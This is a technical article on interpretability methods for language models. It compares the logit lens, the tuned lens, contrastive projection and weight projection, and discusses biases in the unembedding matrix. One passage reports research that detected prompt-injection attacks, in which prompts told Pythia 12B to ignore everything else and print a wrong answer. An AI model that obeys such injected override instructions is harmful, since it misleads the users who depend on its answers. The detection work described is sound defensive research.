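In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens does, but nearly all of the gain comes from the offset b. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses assign almost the same direction to each token, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. When they removed the offset, the KL divergence between the two readouts fell to nearly zero. Better predictions would normally suggest that the matrix A has found the right rotation, but here A was in effect the identity.

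The offset is the same for every input. In the toy model, suppose one early state is (0.3, 0.1), which leans towards Paris, and another is (0.1, 0.3), which leans towards Rome. Suppose also that Rome is by far the most common next word in the training text, and that training sets A to the identity and b to (0, 1).

| State | Logit lens's top token | State plus offset | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
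| (0.3, 0.1) | Paris | (0.3, 1.1) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | Rome | (0.1, 1.3) | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The tuned lens now ranks Rome first for both states. It will be right more often than the logit lens, but it no longer shows the difference between them.

The finding also complicates the original case for the matrix. If drift were mainly a rotation that a matrix could undo, the early layers should need the largest correction, because they are furthest from the output, yet their matrices are close to the identity. One possible reason is that Gurnee and colleagues started their translators at the identity, as Belrose and colleagues do, and short training did not move them far. Another is that these layers contain very little about the next token that any linear map could extract, in which case the average is the best prediction available.

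This matters for a claim in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them later. Using tuned lenses, the paper found that more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early choices changed by the final layer. The paper explains that with so little context available, falling back on word frequencies is the model's best strategy. But it is also the best strategy for a translator, so the guesses could come from the model or from the translator's offset. On the same models, the plain logit lens instead showed mostly rare tokens in early layers.

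The researchers checked the lens for bias. They showed that the tuned lens gives frequent tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does, but a lens consisting only of an offset would do that too. They also argued that if the lens caused the pattern, the pattern should appear at every layer, since every layer's lens is trained the same way. But an offset should dominate only where the hidden state contains little information about the output, which is most likely in early layers.

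In their third and stronger check, they retrained a lens for Pythia 6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. The offset alone can't easily explain this, because training now did little to push it towards "the". Removing the offset and looking again, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Sonnet, would be a more direct test.

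The same doubt applies to another of their results. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns and verbs took until around layer 20. A lens that returned "the" for every early state would also make determiners appear early, whether or not the model had computed that prediction by then.

### Forecasting the output

These criticisms don't apply to using the tuned lens to predict what a model will write. At every depth of Sonnet 4.5, it predicted the output better than the other two lenses, as it should given its training. The Jacobian lens did worst through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage of the Jacobian lens, their own method, because they want it to show intermediate steps. They write that in their experience the tuned lens adds no useful signal to the other two. That judgement is about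 finding intermediate concepts, and other uses need accurate predictions of the output.

One such use is to measure a prompt's prediction depth, which Belrose and colleagues defined as the layer after which the top token stops changing. They compared this depth with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer to the prompt. Prompts that the model learned late also tended to need more layers. This correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On one, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

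*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* checks a tuned-lens finding with a test that doesn't depend on the lens. In multiple-choice tasks, the lens showed the permitted answers moving to the top of the model's ranking by the middle layers, before the model chose among them. To test this, the researchers copied hidden states from a sentiment question, with the answers "positive" and "negative", into a question with the answers A to D. States copied at early layers did little harm, and the model still answered with a letter. States copied at later layers made it answer "positive" or "negative". For GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, the switch came at about the layer the tuned lens had indicated. It didn't for Llama 3 8B, where the lens kept ranking "neutral", which wasn't an option, near the top.

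Forecasts can also help detect attacks. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B questions from nine tasks, some with an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. They recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed from layer to layer, and applied a standard outlier detector fitted only to normal prompts. With the tuned lens, detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most. But a simpler detector, which used the middle layer's hidden state without turning it into words, did at least as well on all but one task.

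A tuned lens shows at most the best prediction that a matrix and an offset can make from a layer, so the library's documentation overstates it by calling this the best prediction that can be made. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, instead placed a small nonlinear network before Gemma-2-2B's output step. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", it gave the right continuation 91% of the time at layer 5, while the logit lens got none right before layer 18. Tuned lenses made answers appear only 2 to 5 layers earlier. But Billa's network, unlike a tuned lens, was trained on the correct answers, so it may have learned the order of the days itself.

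### When the choice of lens changes the result

Billa also found that the logit lens was clearly better for choosing the layer at which to steer. For each kind of question, Billa took the average hidden state on prompts with a particular answer and subtracted the average on the other prompts. Billa then added the difference to the hidden states on those other prompts and measured how much more likely the chosen answer became. The layer chosen with each lens was the one where that lens most often gave the correct answer. The table compares the effect of steering at that layer with the effect at the best of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers.

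| Question type | Best layer | Logit lens's choice | Share of best effect | Tuned lens's choice | Share of best effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
| Sequence | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Word change | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

Billa's explanation is that the added vector acts on the output through the model's own normalisation and W_U, so the logit lens measures what steering relies on, while the tuned lens includes a translation that the model never performs. This would account for layer 21, where the answer may be predictable before it is in a form steering can use. It doesn't account for geography, where the tuned lens was right and the logit lens pointed to a layer at which steering did almost nothing. Some of the figures also rest on very few examples; the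 analogy direction, for instance, came from three prompts with the chosen answer.

Other recent studies found that the choice of lens hardly mattered. One of them, *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), compared how five open models respond when a sentence is deleted from a prompt. At each layer, it took the score for "true" minus the score for "false" and measured how well the changes in that difference correlated between models. Swapping in tuned lenses had no significant effect in an exploratory check with one random seed and 100 test prompts. The measure may partly explain this result, because the offset a tuned lens adds shifts the scores before and after the deletion by the same amount, apart from a small effect of normalisation, and so cancels out. If the offset is the main difference between the lenses in early layers, the results there had to be similar.

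*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the logit lens to judge whether a model had already committed to the correct answer partway through its written reasoning. A tuned lens gave the same yes-or-no verdict at least 99.2% of the time in all four combinations of model and benchmark. However, the tuned lens's translators were fitted on only 30 examples, which is very few for matrices with millions of entries, and most changes in a readout don't change a yes-or-no verdict.

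The same researchers compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model put it into words. At middle layers the two agreed on only 75.6% of the reasoning steps. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes detected the correct answer and the logit lens missed it. The close match between the logit lens and the tuned lens may therefore mean only that both miss the same answers.

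## Frequent words, long vectors and chance matches

All of these lenses end by multiplying a vector by W_U, which introduces its own biases. Some tokens score high for almost any vector. Others match a particular vector by chance, which is hard to avoid with tens of thousands of tokens. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) addresses the first problem by subtracting one hidden state from another before projecting, and the second by using a numerical threshold.

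### Hot dogs and cold dogs

Tuomi's main example uses Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. Phi-2 continues "The hot dog was" with "too spicy for the child" and "The cold dog was" with "shivering in the snow", so it distinguishes the food from the animal. The logit lens doesn't show this distinction at intermediate layers. At the word "was", it returns general-purpose words such as "not", "made" and "more" for both prompts.

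Contrastive projection reads the difference between the two hidden states, taken at the same layer and position:

W_U (h_hot − h_cold) = W_U h_hot − W_U h_cold

Ignoring normalisation, each token's score is its logit under the first prompt minus its logit under the second. The list therefore runs from tokens that the first prompt promotes more to tokens that the second promotes more.

The toy model shows why this helps. Give "the" a longer row, (2, 2) instead of (1, 1), and take two states that lean towards different cities:

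| State | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, (1.2, 0.4) | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Second prompt, (0.4, 1.2) | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Difference, (0.8, −0.8) | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |

"The" comes first for both states. It vanishes from the difference, which has Paris at one end and Rome at the other.

In Phi-2, the hot-minus-cold difference at "was" gave food words from layer 8 on, including "fried", "crispy" and "delicious". The opposite end gave junk such as "Pent" and "ogie" at an earlier layer, and "grooming" and "Paw" by layer 20.

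Tuomi also checked where Phi-2 keeps the distinction by replacing single hidden states in the hot-dog run with those from the cold-dog run. With no state replaced, the probability of a food word as the next token was 0.16. Replacing the state at "dog" reduced this probability to 0.00 at layer 2 but only to 0.13 at layer 20. Replacing the state at "was" made no difference at layer 2 but reduced the probability to 0.00 at layer 20. The food meaning therefore moves from "dog" to "was" partway through the network, which fits the order in which food words became readable at the two positions.

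Researchers use the same subtraction to make many steering vectors. Tuomi multiplies the raw difference by W_U without final normalisation, and reports that this keeps the same top five tokens in Phi-2. But *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examines a Gemma 2 model whose learned normalisation weights run from about −1.1 to 81.5, so leaving them out can change the ranking considerably. The paper calls a projection without them the incorrect lens.

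### Three rules for matching prompts

A difference contains everything that separates two prompts, including things the experimenter didn't mean to vary. Tuomi gives three rules for keeping these out.

The first is to begin both prompts with the same few words. In Phi-2, the first token's hidden state is about twenty times as long as the others (941 against roughly 45 at layer 8), so a small mismatch in it can outweigh the differences at the other tokens. Tuomi tested this by changing one capital letter. The table gives the hot-minus-cold readouts at layer 20, with ranks counted from 0. The cosine similarity compares each difference with the one in the bottom row, where both prompts open with "My grandmother said that".

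| How the two prompts begin | Rank of best food word | Cosine similarity | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with a capital "The" | 3 | 0.85 | tast, circular, price |
| Hot-dog prompt with "The", cold-dog prompt with "the" | 12 | 0.64 | sold, more, circular |
| Both with the grandmother opening | 0 | 1.00 | flavor, tasted, addictive |

The lower-case "the" is unrelated to food or animals, but it pushes the food words down the list. At layer 20, the difference between "The" and "the" had a length of about 40, compared with about 68 for the food contrast, and its readout on its own was meaningless. By layer 24, the food words were back at the top of the list in all three cases.

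The token at the position being read should also be the same in both prompts. Tuomi compared someone reading a novel with someone watching a lecture. When both prompts ended in "dull", the two ends of the list gave words such as "literary" and "lectures" from layer 4. When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", word endings such as "ly" and "ers" appeared instead, and the context became readable only in the last few layers. Although the two adjectives mean nearly the same thing, using both made the difference between the states about ten times longer at layer 1.

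The third rule is to choose a position where the model predicts the same next token for both prompts. Phi-2 predicts "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". At "Japan", this shared prediction cancels in the late-layer difference, which gives words about places at one end and words such as "denomination" at the other. These words reflect the relation named in the prompt. One token later, at "is", the predictions differ and dominate the list, with Tokyo and other capitals at one end and "yen" and "dollar" at the other. This second readout is also informative, but about the answer rather than the relation.

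When no suitable partner prompt exists, one can instead subtract the average state over many ordinary sentences. Tuomi did this with 100 sentences of the same length as the hot-dog prompt. "Delicious" reached the top only at layer 24, because subtracting the average removes only what prose in general has in common, not the more specific features that sentences like the hot-dog prompt share.

### Where the frequent words come from

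Part of the preference for common words is built into the final step. After the rescaling and the gains, GPT-2's final normalisation also adds a learned bias vector β. Multiplying by W_U turns that bias into a fixed bonus or penalty for each token:

logit of t = w_t · (scaled h) + w_t · β

where w_t is the token's row. The second term doesn't depend on the prompt or the layer, so the logit lens adds the same amounts to every readout. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that in GPT-2 Small these amounts have a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often words occur in the training text. In another test on GPT-2 Small, the correlation with the logarithm of token frequency was 0.656, and removing the bias pushed the model's own next token from a median rank of 43 to 910 in the earliest logit-lens readout.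 A high rank for a comma or "the" in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has begun to predict it.

The effect shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies of its training text. Removing β raised it from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 Small but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the largest version, on which nostalgebraist first tried the lens.

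The bias matters most when the vector is very short. *Backward Lens* (2024) projects gradients, the vectors that training uses to adjust a model, and notes that those with near-zero length produce much the same tokens as a vector of zeros. Rescaling them before projection made more of them readable.

Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, normalise without a bias, but frequent words can get their advantage from the hidden state instead. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for coordinates of the last layer that take extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Pythia 12B has 36 such coordinates out of 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and made it use a wider range of tokens. When the researchers kept only those 36 and zeroed the rest, the model predicted "the"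 for about 15,000 of 50,000 passages. Four other models behaved similarly. In OPT-13B and Gemma 9B, removing the extreme coordinates barely changed accuracy, and a 12-billion-parameter StableLM model didn't fit the pattern either.

Since these coordinates are large for most inputs, subtracting one state from another should remove much of their effect. They don't fully explain the function words in Phi-2's middle layers, though, because Macocco and colleagues found that most of these coordinates become extreme only at the last layer. The very large activation on Phi-2's first token is of a different kind, which occurs at a few positions, such as the start of a text or a punctuation mark, and is most prominent in the middle layers. Subtraction removes such activations only if they are the same in both prompts, which explains why one capital letter could distort the result so much.

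### Long rows and movable rows

Subtraction does nothing about the length of the rows of W_U. A logit is a dot product, so it depends on three things:

w_t · h = (length of w_t) × (length of h) × (cosine of the angle between them)

This is how "the" outscored Paris in the toy model. When its row grew from (1, 1) to (2, 2), its logit for the state (1.2, 0.4) doubled to 3.2, although its direction hadn't changed. Paris is still better aligned with the state, with a cosine of 0.95 against 0.89 for "the". A long row that points away from the vector also scores lower than a shorter row in the same direction, so tokens with long rows can take up many of the places at both ends of a contrastive readout.

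Different tokens benefit in different models. In GPT-2, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that tokens the model is unlikely to generate tend to have longer rows. The bias β and the row lengths then have opposite effects, and subtracting one state from another removes only the bias. In a partly trained OLMo-1B, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that row length rises with a token's frequency, then falls for the most common tokens.

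The natural remedy is to rank tokens by cosine, which ignores length. But cosines have an awkward property of their own. If we add the same vector c to every row of W_U, each logit changes by the same amount:

(w_t + c) · h = w_t · h + c · h

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so every probability stays the same. The cosines do change. Here is the toy model with its original rows and then with (3, 0) added to each, again for the state (1.2, 0.4):

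| Token | Row | Logit | Cosine | Shifted row | Logit | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 2.4 | 0.949 | (5, 0) | 6.0 | 0.949 |
| Rome | (0, 2) | 0.8 | 0.316 | (3, 2) | 4.4 | 0.965 |
| the | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 0.894 | (4, 1) | 5.2 | 0.997 |

Both versions give Paris a probability of 0.61, but Paris is the best match by cosine in the first version and the worst in the second. No experiment on the model's predictions could show which cosines are right.

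*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) confirmed the invariance numerically in 100 random variations that combined shifts with changes of coordinates. The probabilities never differed by more than rounding error. The training algorithm partly determines where the rows of a real model end up. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) shows that under plain gradient descent the updates to the rows always sum to zero, so their average never moves. Adam, a much more common algorithm, scales each update separately, so the updates need not sum to zero.

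Researchers commonly subtract the average row from every row before computing cosines. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) proves that this leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. This convention makes cosines comparable between papers, but subtracting an average weighted by token frequency would do so just as well and give different cosines. The difference between two logits doesn't depend on this choice, because a vector subtracted from every row cancels when one row is subtracted from another.

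Models that squeeze their logits into a limited range before softmax, such as Gemma 4, are an exception. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that the squeezing turns a common shift into unequal changes in the logits, which changes the probabilities. The order of the tokens stays the same because the squeezing function always increases.

### The structure of the output matrix

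W_U amplifies some directions of the hidden state much more than others. Singular value decomposition finds these perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value that measures how much W_U amplifies it. Several recent studies use this decomposition to learn what W_U contributes to a readout before the model receives any prompt.

In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) applied it to three models and listed the tokens each direction favours most. In GPT-OSS-120B, the most amplified direction favoured punctuation and words such as "and", "the" and "to". In Gemma-2-2B, it favoured English spellings from before the nineteenth century, when printers used a long form of the letter s. Several directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B favoured Korean characters. Miyashita reads these clusters as traces of each model's training data. That is plausible for the old spellings, but Miyashita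 had no access to the data.

The direction that W_U amplifies most may not affect the prediction. In the toy model with its original rows, this direction is (1, 1), and adding it to a state raises all three logits by 2, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Miyashita decomposed the matrices without first subtracting the average row, so a similar common shift may partly explain why the first singular value in Qwen2.5-1.5B is almost six times the second. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) subtracts the average first, which removes this effect. It reports that even the directions W_U amplifies least have a disproportionate influence on the prediction.

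Frequent words seem to depend on both extremes. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, began with the last-layer vectors that search systems use to represent a whole text. In Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, these vectors read mostly as common, uninformative words, whatever the text was about. To find the cause, they worked backwards from word frequencies to the hidden state that would predict them:

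h_avg = W_U⁺ log p

Here p lists the token frequencies, and W_U⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. They then removed one singular direction at a time from h_avg and recorded how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. Removing the directions with the largest and the smallest singular values changed these logits the most.

Filtering out both groups improved search and similarity scores by up to 14.1%. It might make readouts more informative too, but Wu and colleagues tested only text embeddings. The filter would be a poor fit for predicting a model's next words, because it would remove directions that the model's output depends on. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) likewise finds that only a few directions of the output rows correlate strongly with how probable a token is.

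Tokens that rarely appear in training are another source of junk. Each training step moves the correct token's row towards the current hidden state and all other rows away from it, in proportion to the probability the model gave them. The row of a token that is almost never correct is therefore almost always moved away. Suppose this leaves a rare token in the toy model with the row (−0.5, −0.5). For an ordinary state such as (1.2, 0.4), its logit is −0.8, the lowest of all. If we project an update that points the other way, such as (−0.6, −0.2), the rare token's logit is 0.4 and it ranks first, ahead of Rome at −0.4.

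Whole hidden states seldom point that way, but single updates and differences between states easily can, so it helps to check whether an odd token at the top of such a list received any real training. Miyashita derived a score from the singular directions to find undertrained tokens. In GPT-OSS-120B, the score flagged a Chinese string that users had already reported for causing strange behaviour.

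Even a well-trained row may combine several meanings. "Bug" has one row, whether the text is about insects or software. He et al. trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of W_U to split each one into shared features, and measured how much each feature added to a token's score. For Qwen3.5-2B, they used the eight most informative features for each sense of a word to predict its meaning in new sentences. Average accuracy over 20 ambiguous words was 89.9%, compared with 40.8% when the training labels were shuffled. The hidden state often determines which sense is meant, but a readout that lists only "bug" omits this. The split is approximate, and its accuracy depends on the model. When they rebuilt Gemma-4-E2B's output matrix from its features, the top token stayed the same for only 33% of states.

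### How good a match can chance produce?

Suppose a vector is pure noise, with d independent coordinates that each have mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length is about d, and its dot product with any fixed direction of length 1 follows a standard normal distribution. The probability that one such dot product exceeds a is at most e^(−a²/2). A list of V tokens has two ends, so there are 2V opportunities for a strong match. The expected number of matches stronger than a is then at most

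2V e^(−a²/2)

which equals 1 when a² = 2 ln(2V). A token's direction has to contribute at least this much to stand out from the best accidental matches. If we add a component of size a along one token's row to the noise, the squared length becomes d + a², and the token's share of it is

f* = a² / (d + a²) = 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

Tuomi uses this threshold, f*. For a given token, f is the squared cosine between its row and the vector. A token with f below f* is no better aligned with the vector than the best of many random matches would be.

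Phi-2's vectors have 2,560 coordinates, and its output matrix has 51,200 rows. That makes 2 ln(102,400) about 23.1, and f* = 23.1 / 2,583.1, or about 0.89%. This threshold corresponds to a cosine of only 0.095. In the hot-dog contrast, "delicious" had an f of 1.9% at "was" by layer 24, about twice the threshold. "Fried" came first at "dog" at layer 5, but its f was only 0.6%. It could still come first because the list ranks tokens by dot product, and a long row raises the dot product without improving the alignment.

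"Fried" may be more than a chance match even though it falls below the threshold. In the noise model, an f of 0.6% is a match of about 3.9 standard deviations. Roughly two of the 51,200 tokens would match that well by chance, so finding one by searching the whole list is weak evidence. The probability that a single word chosen beforehand would match that well by chance is about 1 in 20,000, or around 1 in 200 if any of a hundred food words would have counted. The replacement experiment showed that the state at "dog" does carry the food meaning in the early layers.

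The formula also assumes that noise is isotropic, or spread evenly over all directions. Real hidden states are far from isotropic, as the extreme coordinates in Pythia and the long first token in Phi-2 show. If the noise in Phi-2 effectively filled only 500 dimensions, the threshold would rise to about 4.4%, and "delicious" would fail as well. f also changes when a constant vector is added to every row, because it is based on a cosine. The figure of 0.89% is best treated as a rough minimum. Projecting many pairs of prompts that differ in something irrelevant would show directly how strong accidental matches are in a given model.

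Averaging can lift a weak signal above the noise. Tuomi subtracted the hidden states of five partner prompts (cold, angry, old, pet and stray dog) from that of the hot-dog prompt and averaged the results. This keeps what the five differences share and shrinks the unrelated parts by a factor of about √5. In Pythia-1.4B, averaging raised the best food word at "dog" from rank 17 to rank 3. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised the best food word only from rank 60 to rank 20, still below the threshold. A probe trained on ordinary food and animal nouns classified Qwen's "dog" in the hot-dog prompt as food with a probability of 1.00, so the hidden state contained the distinction even though W_U didn't turn it into food words.

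A different safeguard is to compare the expected word with control words of similar frequency. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, did this with Jacobian-lens readouts of Qwen3.6-27B, and also scored them by percentile rank, the share of the vocabulary that a word outranks. With nearly 250,000 tokens, moving from rank 1 to rank 25 changes the percentile by only 0.0001, so percentile rank barely separates words near the top of the list, where the differences matter most. The choice of score could also reverse a result. When the model was given a value and asked to apply a rule to it, the hidden concept's percentile rose by 0.039, but its margin over the control words fell by 1.26.

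### Five versions of one model

If a readout's words reflect what a model computes, retraining the model from scratch should produce similar words. Tuomi tested this with five versions of Pythia-410M and four contrasts: wonderful or terrible, hot or cold, tomorrow or yesterday, and French or Japanese. For each pair of versions, Tuomi divided the number of tokens shared by their top-ten lists by the number of different tokens across both lists. The average was 0.08, which means that two lists typically shared only one or two tokens.

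The intended distinction was much more consistent. In all 20 combinations of version and contrast, the difference vector gave higher scores to words for the intended concept than to words for its opposite. Tuomi concludes that the distinction is common to all the networks while the particular tokens are specific to each, and advises readers to trust the distinction and not the tokens.

The only difference Tuomi mentions between the versions is their starting weights, but each rerun also divides the training text into different batches (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). *PolyPythias* identifies two reruns as outliers, with sudden jumps in the training loss, and Tuomi chose one of them, seed 3. Versions of the same size also agree only moderately in their answers to multiple-choice questions, so some of the variation in the readouts may reflect real differences between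 the models.

An overlap of 0.08 is still far above chance, since two random lists of ten from about 50,000 tokens would almost never share a token. The nationality contrast was fairly consistent, with "Alger" as the first legible token in all five versions and "France", "Belgium" or "Québec" as the second. The sentiment contrast gave results as different as "capturing", "tail" and "empre".

The 20 successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. In three of the four contrasts, Tuomi read the hidden state at the word that differed between the prompts, such as "hot" versus "cold". This breaks the rule about matching the current token, so the score may partly reflect the input word. Tuomi read only the sentiment contrast at a shared word, "I". That contrast passed in all five versions, even though hardly any of its top tokens related to sentiment. This is the experiment's best evidence that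 a distinction can survive when the top tokens are useless.

### The designer's choices

Tuomi picked the published examples from several hundred readings as the most illustrative, and judged by eye whether a list made sense. These examples show that contrastive projection can give clear readouts, but not how often it does. Tuomi also built the prompt pairs by hand. Since the prompts in each pair differ in the intended topics, some agreement between those topics and the readouts is to be expected.

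The method also hides whatever two prompts have in common. The hot-dog contrast could not reveal a thought that Phi-2 has in response to both prompts. Auditors who compare activations to find out what a model believes face the same problem.

Some of what remains in the difference may not affect the model's answer. Tuomi built separate directions for edibility, being a pet and temperature, and found sizeable amounts of all three in the hot-dog difference. At layer 20, Tuomi then moved the cold-dog state towards the hot-dog state along one or more of these directions and measured how much of the combined probability of food and animal words went to food words.

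| Direction changed | Food's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| Edibility | 0.03 |
| Being a pet | 0.01 |
| Temperature | 0.00 |
| Edibility and being a pet | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.99 |

Temperature became readable first, with "hot" and "fiery" near the top at layer 1, and it had no effect on whether Phi-2 then wrote about food or an animal. Edibility gave the clearest words, but changing it did very little unless the state also became less like that of a pet. These results come from one pair of prompts in one model, and the edibility and pet directions overlap somewhat, so the division between them isn't exact.

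## Weights read as words: feed-forward layers and attention heads

Contrasting two prompts works only if someone picks a suitable pair. Projecting weights requires no prompts, so in principle researchers could go through a whole model and write down what each part does. Feed-forward layers are the natural place to start because their arithmetic is simplest.

### Neurons and value vectors

Researchers call a neuron's fixed output vector its value vector, v. A second vector, the key k, determines when the neuron fires. For an input x, the layer's output is a weighted sum of all its value vectors:

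FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …, where m_i = f(x · k_i)

Here f is a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Only the strengths m_i depend on the prompt, so one can project every value vector through W_U in advance and add up the results later. In the toy model, take the neuron from before, with value vector (0.3, −0.1), and a second one with (−0.1, 0.5):

| Vector | Paris | Rome | the |
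|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| v₂ | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2v₁ + v₂ | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| v₁ + 2v₂ | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The same two neurons can favour Paris or Rome, depending on how strongly each one fires.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested whether real value vectors give meaningful lists of tokens. They used the 12-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia with whole words as tokens. They drew ten value vectors at random from each layer, 280 in all. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns in each vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens, spending 8.5 minutes per vector on average. A pattern had to cover at least four tokens. The students described each pattern and marked it as semantic (such as mammals), syntactic (such as past-tense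 verbs) or, for WikiLM, names.

For comparison, the students also read the top tokens for ten random vectors, whose numbers had the same mean and spread as the real weights, and for the outputs of whole layers. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted some pattern.

| What was projected | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 37% | 55% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 23% |
| Whole layer outputs | 46% | 39% |
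| Whole layer outputs, not counting function words and punctuation | 12% | 20% |

These are shares of tokens, not of vectors. In GPT-2, about 11 of the 30 tokens on an average list belonged to a pattern. The random vectors score fairly high because four tokens out of 30 can easily have something in common by chance. Semantic patterns separate value vectors from random ones better. In GPT-2, they covered 24.9% of the tokens for value vectors and 4% for random ones. In WikiLM, the students found no semantic or syntactic patterns in the random vectors, only names, which make up much of the model's vocabulary.

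The true share of meaningful tokens may be higher, since some patterns, such as Geva and colleagues' example of "villages in Europe near rivers", require unusual knowledge to spot. But the random vectors were an easy baseline to beat. They matched the real vectors' mean and spread but not their tendency to favour certain directions, so the comparison can't rule out that almost any direction the model uses a lot would give a partly readable list.

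When function words are left out, a whole layer's output is less readable than the individual value vectors that make it up. The output is a sum of thousands of these vectors, and a few extreme ones can dominate it.

Geva and colleagues also tested an intervention on the 24-layer GPT-2. They picked ten value vectors whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "thank", fixed their strengths at 3, and gave the model 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. An automated classifier judged 58.5% of the continuations toxic before the change and 30.8% after it. Ten vectors that the classifier had selected for their harmless word lists lowered the rate only to 52.7%, so the particular words on the lists mattered. The intervention also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3. All ten hand-picked vectors were in the second half of the network,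 where a projection ignores fewer later layers.

### Projecting without final normalisation

Final normalisation divides the complete last hidden state by a number that depends on everything the layers have added for that prompt, so the scale of a single value vector's contribution is unknown until the model runs. The missing scale doesn't affect how one vector ranks tokens, but leaving out the normalisation's gains or bias can change the order.

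Geva and colleagues multiplied the value vectors by W_U directly, without normalisation. As a check, they also normalised each GPT-2 value vector as if it were a whole hidden state and compared the top 30 tokens from the two methods. The overlap (shared tokens divided by distinct tokens across both lists) averaged 64.5%, or about 23 or 24 shared tokens. The lists agree enough to identify a topic, but not enough to rely on any single token.

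Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, justify the omission by arguing that normalisation changes only a vector's magnitude. This is true of the rescaling, but the gains can also change the vector's direction. It is better to multiply the gains into W_U first, as Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) do in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Normalising each value vector separately would add the bias, which favours frequent words, to thousands of lists, although the model applies it only once.

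### Attention heads as tables of word pairs

An attention head selects which earlier positions to draw on, transforms their vectors, and adds the result to the current position. To transform a vector, the head multiplies it by the value matrix W_V, which compresses it, often to 64 or 128 numbers, and then by the output matrix W_O, which expands it again. Since there is no nonlinear step in between, we can multiply the two matrices into one, W_VO = W_V W_O. If the head attends only to a position with vector x, it adds x W_VO to the current position.

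To read this matrix as words, we feed it the input vector of every token and project what comes out:

M = E W_VO W_Uᵀ

E has one row per input token. M is then a table with a row and a column for every token, and the row for "France" shows what the head would promote after attending to "France". Suppose that in the toy model the input vectors are (0, 1) for "France" and (1, 0) for "Italy", and that a head swaps the two coordinates. Its table then contains these rows:

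| Head attends to | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | 0 | 2 | 1 |

This head turns countries into their capitals. If a head copied words, the largest entries in its table would be on the diagonal, where the row and column belong to the same token. In GPT-2, each head's full table has about 2.5 billion entries, so any interpretation depends on which entries one looks at.

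Dar and colleagues built such tables for all 384 heads of GPT-2 Medium and examined the 50 highest-scoring pairs. Some heads dealt with word parts, others with gender, geography or particular parts of speech. The same method works for the query and key matrices, whose table shows which tokens attract attention from which others. But Dar and colleagues chose the published heads by hand and drew their example neurons from the roughly 5% whose key and value lists overlapped most, so the examples don't show how common such clear cases are.

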